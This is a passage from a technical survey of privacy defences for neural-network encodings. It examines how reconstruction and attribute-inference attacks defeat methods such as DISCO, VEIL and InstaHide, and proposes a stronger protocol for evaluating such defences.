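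How closely an attacker can reconstruct a face depends on which information the code keeps. A decoder trained on squared error does best by producing the average of all the faces that fit the code. If the code contains only the smile and the angle of the head, the result is an average smiling face at that angle, which doesn't identify anyone. If it also contains the shape of the nose and jaw, the average comes closer to one person. A decoder that generates realistic images can fill in sharp detail, but some of it may be invented, so a sharp image does not show that the attack succeeded.

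### Training against a simulated decoder

The most direct defence trains the encoder $E$ and task classifier $C$ adversarially, with a decoder $D$ as the simulated attacker:

$$\min_{E,C}\;\max_{D}\;\;L_{\text{task}}(E,C)\;-\;\lambda\,\Delta\big(x,\,D(E(x))\big)$$

The distance $\Delta$ between the photo and its reconstruction can be a pixel distance, which compares individual pixels, or a perceptual distance, which compares the features that a separate image network computes from the two pictures. A change in brightness can increase the pixel distance even when the face stays recognisable, whereas a perceptual distance responds more to the picture's content.

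*Robust Representation Learning for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Ouaari, Ünal and colleagues, 2023) discusses one such method, adversarial reconstruction learning, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. In tests, the method made reconstruction less effective but not impossible. Even when a reconstruction did not match the original, its skin colour could still suggest the person's ethnicity.

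DeepObfuscator uses MS-SSIM as the distance. As with other adversarial training, a real attacker may build a better decoder than the simulated one.

### How DISCO removes channels

In a convolutional network, a code is a stack of small grids called channels, each showing where a certain pattern appears in the picture. Singh and colleagues found that in encoders trained against an adversary, many channels still contained similar, recognisable versions of the face. Removing some of these channels would not help if an attacker could use the rest.

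DISCO therefore tries to give the channels different content before it removes any:

1. The phone cuts the photo into separate tiles, processes each tile on its own and turns it into one channel.
2. The encoder computes the code from this stack of channels.
3. A small network scores the code's channels for this particular photo, and the phone sets a chosen share of them to zero.
4. The phone sends the remaining channels to the service.

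Only the scoring network learns to defeat a simulated attacker, which can be an attribute classifier or a decoder. Because the encoder learns only the task, the phone can later change the share of removed channels without retraining the encoder, provided the service's classifier has learned to handle different shares. A possible weakness is that the encoder's layers combine channels, so information from one tile can spread into several channels of the final code.

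In Singh and colleagues' test with the search attack, the average SSIM between photos and reconstructions was 0.88 without a defence, 0.68 with adversarial training and 0.38 with DISCO. Task accuracy was 97.4%, 97.2% and 95.7% respectively. Random noise strong enough to prevent reconstruction reduced task accuracy almost to the level of guessing. A trained decoder was a stronger attack on DISCO than the search, but Singh and colleagues report that its reconstructions did not preserve the person's identity.

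### Frequency filtering and a second test of DISCO

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Safe Representation Learning via Frequency Filtering Encoder*, limit the information in the code more directly. Their encoder turns a photo into another image of the same size, then removes almost all of its detail using a Fourier transform. The transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with slow waves forming broad areas of light and colour and rapid ones forming edges and texture.

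The filter keeps only the slowest waves, those in the lowest 1% of the frequency range. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that would leave nine independent numbers for each of the three colours. The result looks like soft patches of colour. Training uses a simulated attribute classifier but no simulated decoder, so the encoder learns to fit information about the task into these few numbers and leave out the sensitive attribute.

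Jeong and colleagues then trained decoders against DISCO, three simpler defences and their own method. They also asked 30 people to name the gender of the reconstructed faces. The table shows the results on CelebA, where the task was to detect a smile. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 57.4% of the time.

| Defence | Smile detection | Gender classifier | MS-SSIM of reconstructions | Gender named correctly by people |
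|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 85.4% | 91.7% | 0.78 | over 90% |
| Filter without an encoder | 63.7% | 76.5% | 0.54 | 56.9% |
| Encoder without the filter | 93.1% | 87.2% | 0.88 | over 90% |
| DISCO | 91.0% | 61.2% | 0.76 | over 90% |
| Encoder with the filter | 93.3% | 61.6% | 0.47 | 45.8% |

DISCO had the lowest classifier accuracy in the table and on two other datasets, yet people recognised the gender in its reconstructions more than 90% of the time. The decoder could only have obtained a stranger's gender from that stranger's code, so the classifier's 61.2% accuracy greatly understated what the code revealed.

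Some of the gap may have other causes. DISCO's figures for classifiers exactly match those that Singh and colleagues published, which suggests that Jeong and colleagues copied them instead of repeating the test. They must have run DISCO themselves to obtain the reconstructions, and their version may have leaked more. They also chose 30 photos in which a classifier had already identified the gender correctly, so these faces were probably easier than average. Jeong and colleagues all work at the company Deeping Source and were comparing DISCO with their own method.

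Their filter did well in the same test. People gave the right gender in 45.8% of answers and said they could not judge in 7.0%. Among the answers that named a gender, about 49% were correct, which is about what guessing would give. The reconstructed faces also looked much alike, as expected if the decoder could recover little more than an average face from the code.

The filter's radius affects privacy more than task accuracy. On another face dataset, where the task was to predict gender and the hidden attribute was race, tripling the radius left task accuracy near 89%. But it raised the accuracy of race inference from 23.6% to 30.5%, compared with 19.0% for guessing.

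### Why similarity scores can miss a recognisable person

The study with people measured gender, and no result in it shows how often someone could identify the person. Researchers often use SSIM or MS-SSIM as a substitute for such a test, but these scores measure something different. SSIM compares two pictures patch by patch. In each patch it multiplies a comparison of brightness, a comparison of contrast and a comparison of structure, which is essentially the correlation between the two sets of pixel values:

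$$\frac{\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

Here $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the pixel values in the two patches, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations.

A low structure score can be misleading. A photographic negative has the lowest possible score because its pixel values have a correlation of −1 with the original's, but anyone can recover the photo by inverting it. Shifting a picture by a few pixels can also lower the score considerably without making the face any harder to recognise.

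The score also gives no special weight to the features that identify someone. Background, hair and clothing may fill most of a portrait, and the eyes and nose only a small part. A reconstruction with the right face but the wrong background can therefore score poorly, while photos of two different people in the same pose and lighting can score well.

Jeong and colleagues found that DISCO's reconstructions had a slightly lower MS-SSIM than those from noisy photos, but people recognised the gender in over 90% of both. When the MS-SSIM was 0.54, people's answers were close to chance. These results do not establish a safe threshold between 0.54 and 0.76, because the relationship between MS-SSIM and recognition could be different for other pictures or decoders, or for recognising individuals rather than gender.

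The score also depends on the attack. DISCO's average SSIM was 0.38 with Singh and colleagues' search and 0.58 with Jeong and colleagues' trained decoder, although the two tests also differed in other ways. Counting how often a face recogniser, given the reconstructions, picks the right person from a large collection would measure identity leakage more directly.

### Sparse coding layers

Sparse coding removes detail inside the network without a simulated attacker. Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, insert layers that describe their input with a small number of patterns from a learned dictionary $\Omega$. For each input $x$, such a layer finds the representation $r$ that solves

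$$\min_r\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-r\circledast\Omega\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert r\rVert_1$$

The operation $\circledast$ rebuilds the input from the chosen patterns. The first term favours accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $r$ to zero. A sparse autoencoder computes its code in a single pass, but here the units compete over several steps, with active units suppressing others that represent similar patterns.

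The network alternates sparse layers with ordinary ones. Dibbo and colleagues intend the first sparse layer to discard unnecessary detail and the later ones to stop the ordinary layers from rebuilding it.

The design was tested on five image datasets against three strong attackers. One saw the full output of the last hidden layer, and another saw that of the first linear layer. Both had many examples from the real training data to train a decoder on. The third used an image generator and the model's predictions to produce likely training images. Classification accuracy was similar to or higher than that of other defences. The reconstructions were between 1.1 and 11.7 times worse on two measures of image quality, and between 1.1 and 720 times worse on SSIM.

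The largest ratio is hard to interpret. Lowering SSIM from 0.36 to 0.0005 is a 720-fold reduction, but so is lowering it from 0.036 to 0.00005, where both scores indicate almost no similarity. The objective also has no term for identity or gender. Its first term keeps whatever describes the picture most efficiently, which for a portrait may include the outline of the face. Dibbo and colleagues argue that even a perfect attacker could recover only an image without detail, but people can often recognise someone from such an image.

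### Sharing codes in place of training data

The defences described so far protect data sent to a trained model. A hospital might instead want a cloud company to train a model on patient records without seeing them. Ouaari and colleagues (IEEE Access, 2025) propose that the hospital train an autoencoder on its own computers and send the company only the codes and their labels.

The code combines the outputs of several encoder layers and has 480 entries. The "multi-objective" training minimises the reconstruction loss and the classification loss together. A third term pulls the codes of each class towards a common centre, and a fourth keeps a two-entry summary of the code aligned with the first two principal components of the data.

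Classifiers trained on the codes did about as well as those trained on the original data. On MNIST handwritten digits, the best classifier trained on codes had an F1 score of 99.4 out of 100, compared with 99.3 for a standard image network trained on the original pictures. On gene measurements from leukaemia patients, the best scores were 84.0 with the codes and 83.8 with the original data.

The privacy claim is difficult to support because the reconstruction loss trains the encoder to keep what a decoder needs to rebuild the input, and the hospital has such a decoder. The protection therefore depends on what the attacker lacks. Ouaari and colleagues assume that the cloud does not know the encoder, the type of data or the number of values in each record.

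This assumption can fail if the hospital lets other institutions use the finished model, because those institutions need the encoder to prepare their own data. Ouaari and colleagues acknowledge that if one of them cooperated with the cloud, the two could train a decoder and apply it to the hospital's codes, but they assume that this does not happen. Their 2023 preprint discusses the threat but does not test any attack.

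### VEIL's claim that inversion is impossible

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) develops this approach into a system called VEIL. Samuelson is an executive vice president at Integrated Quantum Technologies and promotes VEIL to businesses such as banks and hospitals, and so has a commercial interest in a favourable result.

VEIL's default training leaves out the reconstruction loss, and its codes can be very short, with two entries in several tests. The encoder stays with the database, and only codes leave. Samuelson assumes that an attacker in the cloud cannot run the encoder and does not know what kind of data the encoder processes.

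The paper describes inversion as logically impossible, and its proof uses a standard result from topology. If inputs can vary freely in $D$ dimensions and a continuous encoder maps them to fewer dimensions, some different inputs must share a code, so no decoder can recover every input exactly.

However, an attacker does not need to recover the input exactly. Two photos of the same person that differ slightly in brightness might share a code, and recovering either one would identify the person. Real inputs also do not vary freely in every dimension, as the records of height in three units show. The theorem also concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real dataset is finite, so sixty thousand pictures could each have a different two-entry code.

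Two further calculations in the paper are misleading. Samuelson puts the chance of recovering a record of $D$ 32-bit numbers at about $1/2^{32D}$, even for an attacker who knows the encoder. This figure would be right only if the code revealed nothing and every combination of values, including random noise, were equally likely.

The paper argues that the average uncertainty is infinite for an attacker who does not know $D$. It adds up the uncertainty $H_d$ for every possible dimension $d$, weighted by its probability $p_d$, and states that the sum diverges even if the probabilities fall exponentially. But with fixed-precision numbers, the uncertainty grows at most in proportion to $d$, so the sum is finite when the probabilities fall exponentially. For example, it equals 2 if $p_d=1/2^d$ and $H_d=d$.

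Samuelson also ran attacks on eight datasets, including credit records and mammograms. In these attacks, the attacker had matched pairs of codes and original records, which is more than VEIL's threat model allows. A trained decoder did not significantly outperform a baseline that ignored the code and predicted the average or most common value of each feature.

The MNIST result shows that this test was too weak. A simple classifier identified the digit from the two-entry code with 98.6% accuracy. An attacker could therefore determine the digit and output the average picture of that digit, which would be closer to the original than the average of all digits. The decoder did no better than the overall average, so it missed information that was in the code. Another attack in the same paper used these codes to tell odd digits from even ones with an accuracy 35 percentage points above the baseline.

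VEIL's task accuracy was high because the encoder had already learned to separate the digits, leaving little for the cloud to learn. Logistic regression was 92.4% accurate on the original pictures and 98.6% on the codes.

### What encoding each record cannot provide

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied encoding training data and then training an ordinary model on the result. They proved that if the encoder handles records separately from their labels, useful learning can conflict with even a weak form of privacy called indistinguishability.

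One definition of a private encoding uses a game. The attacker chooses two records with the same label, such as two photos of smiling people, and receives an encoding of one of them. The encoding is private if no efficient attacker can tell which record it came from much more often than by guessing. Because the labels are the same, the attacker cannot win just by working out the label.

Their main theorem for such encodings makes four assumptions:

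- The encoder processes the inputs separately from the labels.
- The same encoding method supports many sufficiently different yes-or-no tasks. Whatever list of answers one writes down, at least 99% of random records have different answers on at least a share $\gamma$ of the tasks.
- Classifiers trained on encoded data can answer the tasks for a new encoded record, with an average error rate of $\varepsilon$.
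- The attacker can run the encoder and the training procedure and can draw more records of the same kind.

The attacker trains one classifier for each task and applies them all to the encoding. If it came from the first record, most answers should match that record's true answers. The share of mismatches then reaches $\gamma$ in at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of cases. If it came from the other record, the share reaches $\gamma$ in about 99% of cases. The attacker names the second record when it does, so the rates at which this guess is right and wrong differ by at least

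$$0.99-\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

With an error rate of 5% and $\gamma=0.4$, the difference is at least 0.865, and the attacker picks the right record at least 93% of the time. The more accurately an encoding supports a wide range of tasks, the more it reveals about the original data.

A second theorem, for encoders designed for one task, shows that either an attacker can have some success in the game or someone can use the method to build an almost perfect classifier. Suppose that classifiers give the wrong answer for 10% of encoded photos, and that nobody can build a smile detector with 95% accuracy. Some smiling faces must then have encodings that often look like those of unsmiling faces. An attacker who chooses one such face and one that the classifier handles well can be right at least 67.5% of the time.

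Carlini and colleagues also proved a result for encoders that process the whole training set at once. It guarantees an attack on two datasets that differ in one record, but the guaranteed advantage over guessing shrinks as the dataset grows. For 1,000 records, it is well below a tenth of a percentage point. The result matters for a cryptographic guarantee but does not provide a practical attack on its own.

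None of these theorems rules out protection against reconstruction. Deciding which of two known photos produced a code is much easier than rebuilding an unknown photo. An encoder for one task can even win the game perfectly by replacing every photo with its correct label, "smiling" or "not smiling". All smiling photos then share one code, but the encoder must already be a perfect smile detector, so there is no learning left for the cloud to do. VEIL's training pushes its codes closer to such labels.

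The attacks on separately encoded records also require access to the encoder. VEIL and the multi-objective autoencoder assume that the cloud has no such access, so the theorems do not directly apply there. But an attacker who can run a deterministic encoder does not need the theorems to tell which of two candidate records produced a code. The attacker can encode both and check which result matches, unless both records have the same code.

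### How attackers rebuilt InstaHide's images

InstaHide disguises training images without using an autoencoder, but it shows how the ability to distinguish codes can lead to full reconstruction. It blends two private images with several public ones using random weights, then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. It blends the two private labels with the same weights. The scheme won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, and its developers published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images.

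Carlini and colleagues solved the challenge in under an hour of computation, with four main steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel, which makes the sign flips irrelevant.
2. Use a neural network to judge whether two encodings contain the same private image. It was right 91% of the time, and a second network that compared each encoding with four others from a group was right 96% of the time. This allowed them to match each encoding to its two private images.
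3. Read the blending weights from the published labels.
4. Search for the 100 images that best explain all the encodings together, treating the public images as noise.

The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images. Each appeared in many encodings, so the noise from the public images largely averaged out. Blending in more public images would not have helped, because their sum becomes more like ordinary random noise, which the attack handles better.

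Releasing only one encoding of each image was not safe either. In a test on another dataset, each encoding combined one private image with three public ones, and the attacker had the full collection of public images. A neural network predicted the missing signs, and the attacker then repeatedly subtracted the public image that looked most similar to the blend. This identified all three public images in 69% of cases. When the network recovered the signs accurately, subtracting the public images left a nearly perfect copy of the private image.

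## Attackers who train against the finished defence

The attackers who reconstructed InstaHide's images knew how it worked and designed their method around it. Published tests of autoencoder defences often use a much weaker attacker, the adversary that the encoder was trained against. If that adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the encoder has learned to defeat that network, but other networks may still succeed.

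The encoder has a large advantage during training over the adversary it trains against. Its gradients depend on the patterns the adversary currently uses, so each update disrupts those patterns. The adversary then gets a few updates to find others before the encoder changes again. Photos usually contain many cues to the same fact. A face might reveal gender through the eyebrows, jaw and hairline, and disrupting one cue leaves the rest. An attacker who starts training after the encoder is finished has plenty of time to find the remaining cues.

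This would explain why, in the experiment by Pittaluga and colleagues, accuracy at detecting army bases rose from 51.1% for the training-time adversary to 84.3% for a new classifier. They also found that it helped to cut the encoder's learning rate tenfold over the course of training while keeping the adversary's constant, so that the adversary could adapt faster than the encoder changed.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) better isolates the effect of training an attacker against a finished encoder. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets to predict either the mood of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, while hiding a fact about the tweet's author. In every case, the adversary used during training ended near 50% accuracy, which is chance. They then trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets,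 so the main difference was that the encoder no longer changed.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, no defence | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | age, under 35 or not | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but less than a quarter for gender and age. The race labels stand for two dialects, African-American and Standard American English. DeepObfuscator reported leakage of only 52.78% for the same task and dialects, but that figure came from an adversary trained alongside the encoder.

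Testing on the encoder's own training tweets also favoured the defence. When Elazar and Goldberg used 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the attacker's accuracy in the first row rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. They also tried strengthening the defence with larger adversaries, a heavier privacy weight and several adversaries at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely. Restarting the adversary at intervals brought no further improvement.

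A built-in classifier's accuracy can also be misleading if the classifier is applied to the wrong vector. For example, one variant of TEMPER applies its privacy term to the noisy code instead of the stored template. Öztürk and colleagues found that this variant's built-in classifier predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy at four privacy weights, while a separately trained network reached at least 62.2% on the stored templates.

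### De-censoring a code

Song and Shmatikov call a code censored if the encoder's training tried to remove an attribute from it. Their de-censoring attack first translates censored codes into the codes of a network that never tried to hide anything. It has five steps:

1. The attacker trains an ordinary network on the auxiliary data to predict the sensitive attribute directly from the inputs. The front part of this network is an uncensored encoder, $E_{\text{aux}}$.
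2. The attacker runs each auxiliary example $x$ through both encoders, which gives a censored code $E(x)$ and an uncensored code $E_{\text{aux}}(x)$.
3. The attacker trains a map $T$ to turn the censored code into the uncensored one, by minimising $\lVert T(E(x))-E_{\text{aux}}(x)\rVert^2$.
4. Alongside the map, the attacker trains a classifier to predict the attribute from $T(E(x))$.
5. The attacker applies the map and then the classifier to the victim's code $z^*$.

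Like the basic attack on codes, this attack requires only labelled examples and the ability to run the encoder. The map cannot restore information that the censored code lacks. It probably helps because the attacker learns more from each photo, which provides a vector of features useful for recognising the attribute as well as the single label used in the basic attack.

Song and Shmatikov tested the attack on adversarially trained encoders and on encoders trained with the information penalty of Moyer and colleagues. The table shows the attacker's accuracy, with arrows from the result of the basic attack to that of the de-censoring attack.

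| Data | Hidden attribute | Guessing | No defence, basic attack | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Health | age | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00% → 32.55% | 26.60% → 27.05% |
| UTKFace | race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28% → 59.38% | 53.30% → 54.31% |
| FaceScrub | identity | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23% → 40.37% | 10.61% → 16.40% |
| Places365 (photos of places) | type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56% → 19.71% | 2.29% → 3.10% |
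| Twitter | author | 6.93% | 38.46% | 34.27% → 36.55% | – |
| Yelp | author | 15.88% | 33.09% | 27.32% → 31.36% | – |

On FaceScrub, the attack on censored codes reached 40.37%, above the 33.65% for undefended codes. The 33.65% comes from the basic attack, so the comparison doesn't show that censoring made the faces easier to identify. A stronger attack would probably have done better on the undefended codes too, in which case the usual baseline understates how much an ordinary network reveals.

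The information penalty resisted these attacks better, according to Song and Shmatikov because it limits information about the input in general. On FaceScrub, it kept gender accuracy at 97.66%, compared with 98.77% without a defence. The attacker still identified the person in 16.40% of cases, more than eleven times the rate of guessing. On PIPA, where the task is to recognise faces, the penalty lowered task accuracy from 77.34% to 29.64%.

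Putting more weight on the adversary damaged the main task and barely reduced leakage on FaceScrub and Twitter, and it increased leakage on UTKFace and Yelp. An earlier evaluation of adversarial censoring reported much less leakage, but its attacker was a logistic regression, which is weaker than the network the encoder had trained against.

Censoring one layer also leaves the other layers usable. An attacker who obtains the whole model can take the features from an earlier layer, add a new classifier and fine-tune on a small labelled set. Song and Shmatikov tried this on a FaceScrub network after lightly censoring its last layer. A model built on the third layer identified people 7.42 percentage points more accurately than one trained from scratch on the same small set. Censoring the first layer blocked this, but at the strongest setting it also reduced accuracy on the main task by 45 points.

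### Attributes nobody listed

Adversarial training can hide only attributes that someone has listed in advance and labelled in varied examples. If every training face is white, for example, the adversary can predict race correctly without using the code, so the encoder gets no training signal to remove race from it. The code can still reveal race, as it did with Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race.

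Defences that limit the code as a whole reduce leakage even about attributes missing from the training data, though they give no control over which ones. When Öztürk and colleagues kept only the first 42 principal components of each face embedding, a step that uses no labels, ethnicity leakage fell from 90.0% to 48.5%, where chance is 25%. Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that no known technique can censor an attribute missing from the training data is therefore too strong for these defences, although it is right for those that target a particular attribute.

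Hiding one attribute may do little to hide others. Pittaluga and colleagues trained an encoder to hide army bases and reveal airport terminals, then tested it on categories it had not been trained to hide or reveal. New classifiers detected airfields with 83.6% accuracy and hockey arenas with 82.1%. Accuracy on the original photos was 98.2% and 99.5% respectively, so the encoder had removed much of the information about these categories, but guessing would have given only 50%.

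### How the choice of attacker decides the result

LEACE, a linear erasure method, changes a set of embeddings as little as possible while preventing linear classifiers from predicting an attribute. It doesn't use an autoencoder, but it clearly shows how much a defence's success depends on the attacker. Öztürk and colleagues applied it to face embeddings and attacked the result using a linear classifier and a neural network with four hidden layers.

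| Attribute and attacker | Original embeddings | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, linear | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| Gender, neural network | 95.8% | 96.0% |

For ethnicity after LEACE, the linear attacker reached 26.0% and the neural network 89.5%. LEACE protects against linear classifiers, as intended, but testing it with only a linear attacker would make it appear to have removed gender and ethnicity from the templates. PFRNet's matched averages failed in the same way. Öztürk and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a nonlinear version of erasure defeated one nonlinear attacker but not others.

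A neural network attacker can also miss information that a simpler attacker finds. In one ablation of TEMPER, a neural network inferred gender with 50.0% accuracy and a linear classifier with 50.8%, but an attacker that looked up the most similar labelled templates reached 64.3%. Testing with only the first two attackers would have made the templates look perfectly private, although these templates were useless for recognising people anyway.

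Small choices in training the attacker also affect its accuracy. Some defences map all templates into a narrow region, so the templates differ only slightly. Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network on such templates without rescaling the inputs or balancing the two genders. It labelled every test face as male, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. Their standard attacker, which includes both steps, reached 70.4% on the same templates.

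A large attacking network can also memorise the people in its training data instead of learning what distinguishes the groups, because each person has one gender label. Against TEMPER with 42 entries and $\lambda=30$, the neural network was 88.7% accurate on the people it had trained on but only 51.7% accurate on new people. Some of that gap could come from a poorly chosen attacker, so Öztürk and colleagues also tried selecting the network by its accuracy on people held out from its training. For templates that were still useful and leaked little, this and their other extra attacks changed the measured leakage by at most 3.5 points.

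The choice of training data had a much larger effect in one case. Öztürk and colleagues usually trained their attackers on VGGFace2, where 77% of the photos with ethnicity labels show white people, and tested them on RFW, which has four groups of similar size. They also split RFW into two halves with different people, trained attackers on one half and tested them on the other. Against one version of TEMPER, ethnicity leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, enough to change its ranking against other methods. The more balanced groups and the greater similarity between training and test photos may each explain part of the increase.

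Some defences need to be tested with an attack designed specifically for them. PE-MIU cuts each template into blocks and shuffles them, which hinders a classifier that relies on every number being in its usual place. An adaptive attacker can learn what ordinary embeddings look like and use this to put the blocks back in order. For the larger block sizes, this attack brought leakage to within 11 points of the undefended level.

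### Speech and the attacker's most confident matches

*VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) tested a speech anonymiser that resembles the encoder–decoder anonymisers for faces. The anonymiser reduces a recording to its pitch and a compressed description of the speech sounds, adds another speaker's embedding and synthesises a new recording. The attacker can run the anonymiser and tries to decide whether two anonymised recordings come from the same person.

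They compared a ready-made speaker recogniser with one fine-tuned on anonymised speech from a different collection than the test recordings. The attacker had up to 200 recordings of each candidate speaker, and either averaged the recordings' embeddings or used only the closest match. The table shows the results with 200 recordings per speaker. The last two columns give the share of true matches that the attacker found while wrongly matching only 0.1% or 0.01% of pairs from different speakers.

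| Recogniser | Comparison | Equal error rate | True matches at 0.1% | True matches at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | average | 47.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ready-made | closest match | 48.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned | average | 36.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned | closest match | 20.8% | 58.7% | 52.8% |

Fine-tuning and the closest match broke the anonymiser only when combined. The figures at a false-match rate of 0.01% are less certain than those at 0.1%, because 0.01% of the 50,000 different-speaker pairs (half the test set) is only about five false matches.

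With 30 recordings per speaker, the fine-tuned recogniser had a similar equal error rate with averaging (36.3%) and with the closest match (35.1%). But at a false match rate of 0.01%, it found 0.18% of the true matches with averaging and 18.83% with the closest match. Each very confident match identifies someone, but a few of them barely change the equal error rate because it also includes all the pairs about which the attacker is unsure.

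In the same study, Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tried to infer gender and accent. Comparing the similarity of embeddings gave near-random results, even after fine-tuning, but logistic regression on embeddings from the ready-made models classified both attributes almost perfectly. This again shows that testing with a weak attacker can be misleading. However, the logistic regression result may not measure leakage about the original speaker. The replacement voices were chosen for particular attributes, so the classifier may have partly recognised the gender and accent of the replacement.

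### What a successful or failed attack proves

No attacker can have a lower average cross-entropy than the ideal adversary's $H(s)-I(s;z)$, the uncertainty about the attribute minus the code's information about it. If an attacker's average loss on new people is $L$, it follows that

$$I(s;z)\;\ge\;H(s)-L$$

Öztürk and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the attribute's true probabilities, given the code, and the probabilities the attacker predicts. An attack can therefore fail either because the code contains little information about the attribute or because the gap is large, and it is impossible to tell which from the attacker's loss.

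A similar bound works with accuracy. For $k$ equally common groups and an attacker whose balanced accuracy $b$ is at least $1/k$,

$$I(s;z)\;\ge\;\log_2 k\;-\;h(b)\;-\;(1-b)\log_2(k-1)$$

Here $h(b)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $b$. With two groups of equal size, gender has one bit of uncertainty. The neural network's 96.0% accuracy after LEACE implies that the templates contain at least 0.76 bits about gender. The linear attacker's 48.0% accuracy is compatible with any amount from zero to one bit.

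Ethnicity has two bits of uncertainty when there are four equal groups. For TEMPER, the increase in attack accuracy from 36.2% to 53.4% raises the lower bound on how much the templates reveal about ethnicity from 0.04 to 0.26 bits. The templates were the same in both tests, so the bound rose only because the second attacker was more accurate, and a third attacker might raise it further.

Encryption is an extreme example of why an attacker's failure puts no upper bound on how much information leaks. A well-encrypted gender label looks like random noise, and no classifier that anyone could realistically train would beat chance, but anyone with the key can still recover the gender exactly. An encoder is unlikely to learn real encryption by accident, but it can easily learn a pattern that one type of classifier misses.

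### Whether real attackers have labels

Defenders can object that a real attacker rarely has thousands of labelled codes. This objection is strongest against tests that use labels from the victims, such as the attack on sensor autoencoders that used a leaked fifth of the rewritten data.

The defence is much weaker when attackers can train on strangers' data, because anyone who can run the encoder can produce labelled codes from public photos. The attackers who recovered gender after LEACE trained on one collection of faces and attacked another, and the fine-tuned speaker recogniser also worked across collections. Osorio-Roig and colleagues needed only a small labelled collection.

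Attackers therefore often find it harder to get access to the encoder than to get labels. A company that transforms face templates on its own servers can keep the transformation secret, and an outsider with only stolen templates could not produce matching examples to train on. But an encoder that runs on users' phones is hard to keep secret. If a secret encoder leaks later, templates stolen years earlier become vulnerable, and the people they came from cannot change their faces.

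Labels can be scarce for some attributes, such as a rare illness that might show in the way someone walks. Attackers may also lack data that closely resemble the victims'. The higher figure for TEMPER's ethnicity leakage required labelled templates of several thousand people from the same collection as the victims. Such data are hard to get, though a thief who stole templates together with names could look up some of those people to label their templates.

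A defence can reasonably rely on such obstacles if its designers say so. For some systems, it is useful to know that attackers without labelled examples did no better than chance. But this result does not show that the encoder has removed the attribute, and it may no longer hold once someone publishes a new dataset.

### A protocol for testing a finished defence

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found similar problems in tests of membership inference. For the five defences they examined, including SELENA, they found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage about tenfold. Those evaluations averaged results over the whole dataset, used attacks that did not suit the defence, and compared the defence with weak alternatives.

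Their main experiment used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of a picture collection, to measure how easily an attacker could detect each picture's presence in the training set. The average result understated the risk to some pictures. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 4% of members across the collection, but it detected the most vulnerable picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures had wrong labels or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land.

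Measuring this for every defence would take too much computation. Aerni and colleagues therefore insert 500 deliberately vulnerable examples, called canaries, and need only 64 models. Mislabelled pictures work well as canaries for ordinary classifiers, but a defence that ignores labels during part of its training needs different ones.

Attribute inference has the same problem with averages. An attacker who is certain about 10% of people and guesses for the rest has an accuracy of only 55% on a yes-or-no attribute. Combined with the other findings, this suggests the following procedure:

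1. Fix the defence completely, and disregard the accuracy of the adversary that it trained against.
2. State what the attacker has, including access to the encoder and the number and source of labelled examples. Attack the exact vector that the system stores or releases.
3. Use different people to train the defence, train the attackers and test them. Otherwise an attacker may recognise individuals, or the defence may look better than it would on new data.
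4. Train several kinds of attacker, including a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour search and a neural network at least as large as the training-time adversary. Rescale the inputs and balance the groups. Continue until accuracy stops improving, then lower the learning rate and continue until it stops again, as Pittaluga and colleagues did. Report the strongest result.
5. Add an attack designed for the defence. This could mean de-censoring for an adversarially trained encoder, or averaging repeated outputs for one that adds noise.
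6. Train the attackers once on public data and once on labelled data that closely resemble the victims', and report both results.
7. Check that the attackers succeed on undefended codes. Then shuffle the attribute labels between people to find out how high the best of several attackers can score by luck. For gender, Öztürk and colleagues found that luck alone could explain scores of up to about 51.4%, depending on the version of the defence.
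8. Report how many people the attacker identifies, or whose attribute the attacker infers, at a very low rate of false positives. Include people who are unusual for their group, since an average may conceal how exposed they are.
9. Compare the defence with a simple alternative at the same task accuracy. For membership inference, Aerni and colleagues used training with differential privacy, with so little noise that the formal guarantee became meaningless. It still protected better than all five defences. For a face template, the corresponding test is to keep fewer principal components and see whether the autoencoder does any better.

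## How much accuracy privacy costs

Hiding an attribute usually makes a network less accurate at its task, so a fair comparison of defences has to consider both leakage and accuracy. Some of the loss is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are correlated. The rest varies greatly between methods.

### Why correlation forces a loss

Suppose a classifier answers a yes-or-no question, and the correct answer is "yes" for 70% of people in group A and 30% of people in group B. Suppose also that the codes are independent of the group. The classifier sees only the codes, so it answers "yes" for the same share $q$ of people in both groups. In group A that share should be 70%, so at least $|0.7-q|$ of the answers are wrong. In group B, at least $|q-0.3|$ are wrong. Together,

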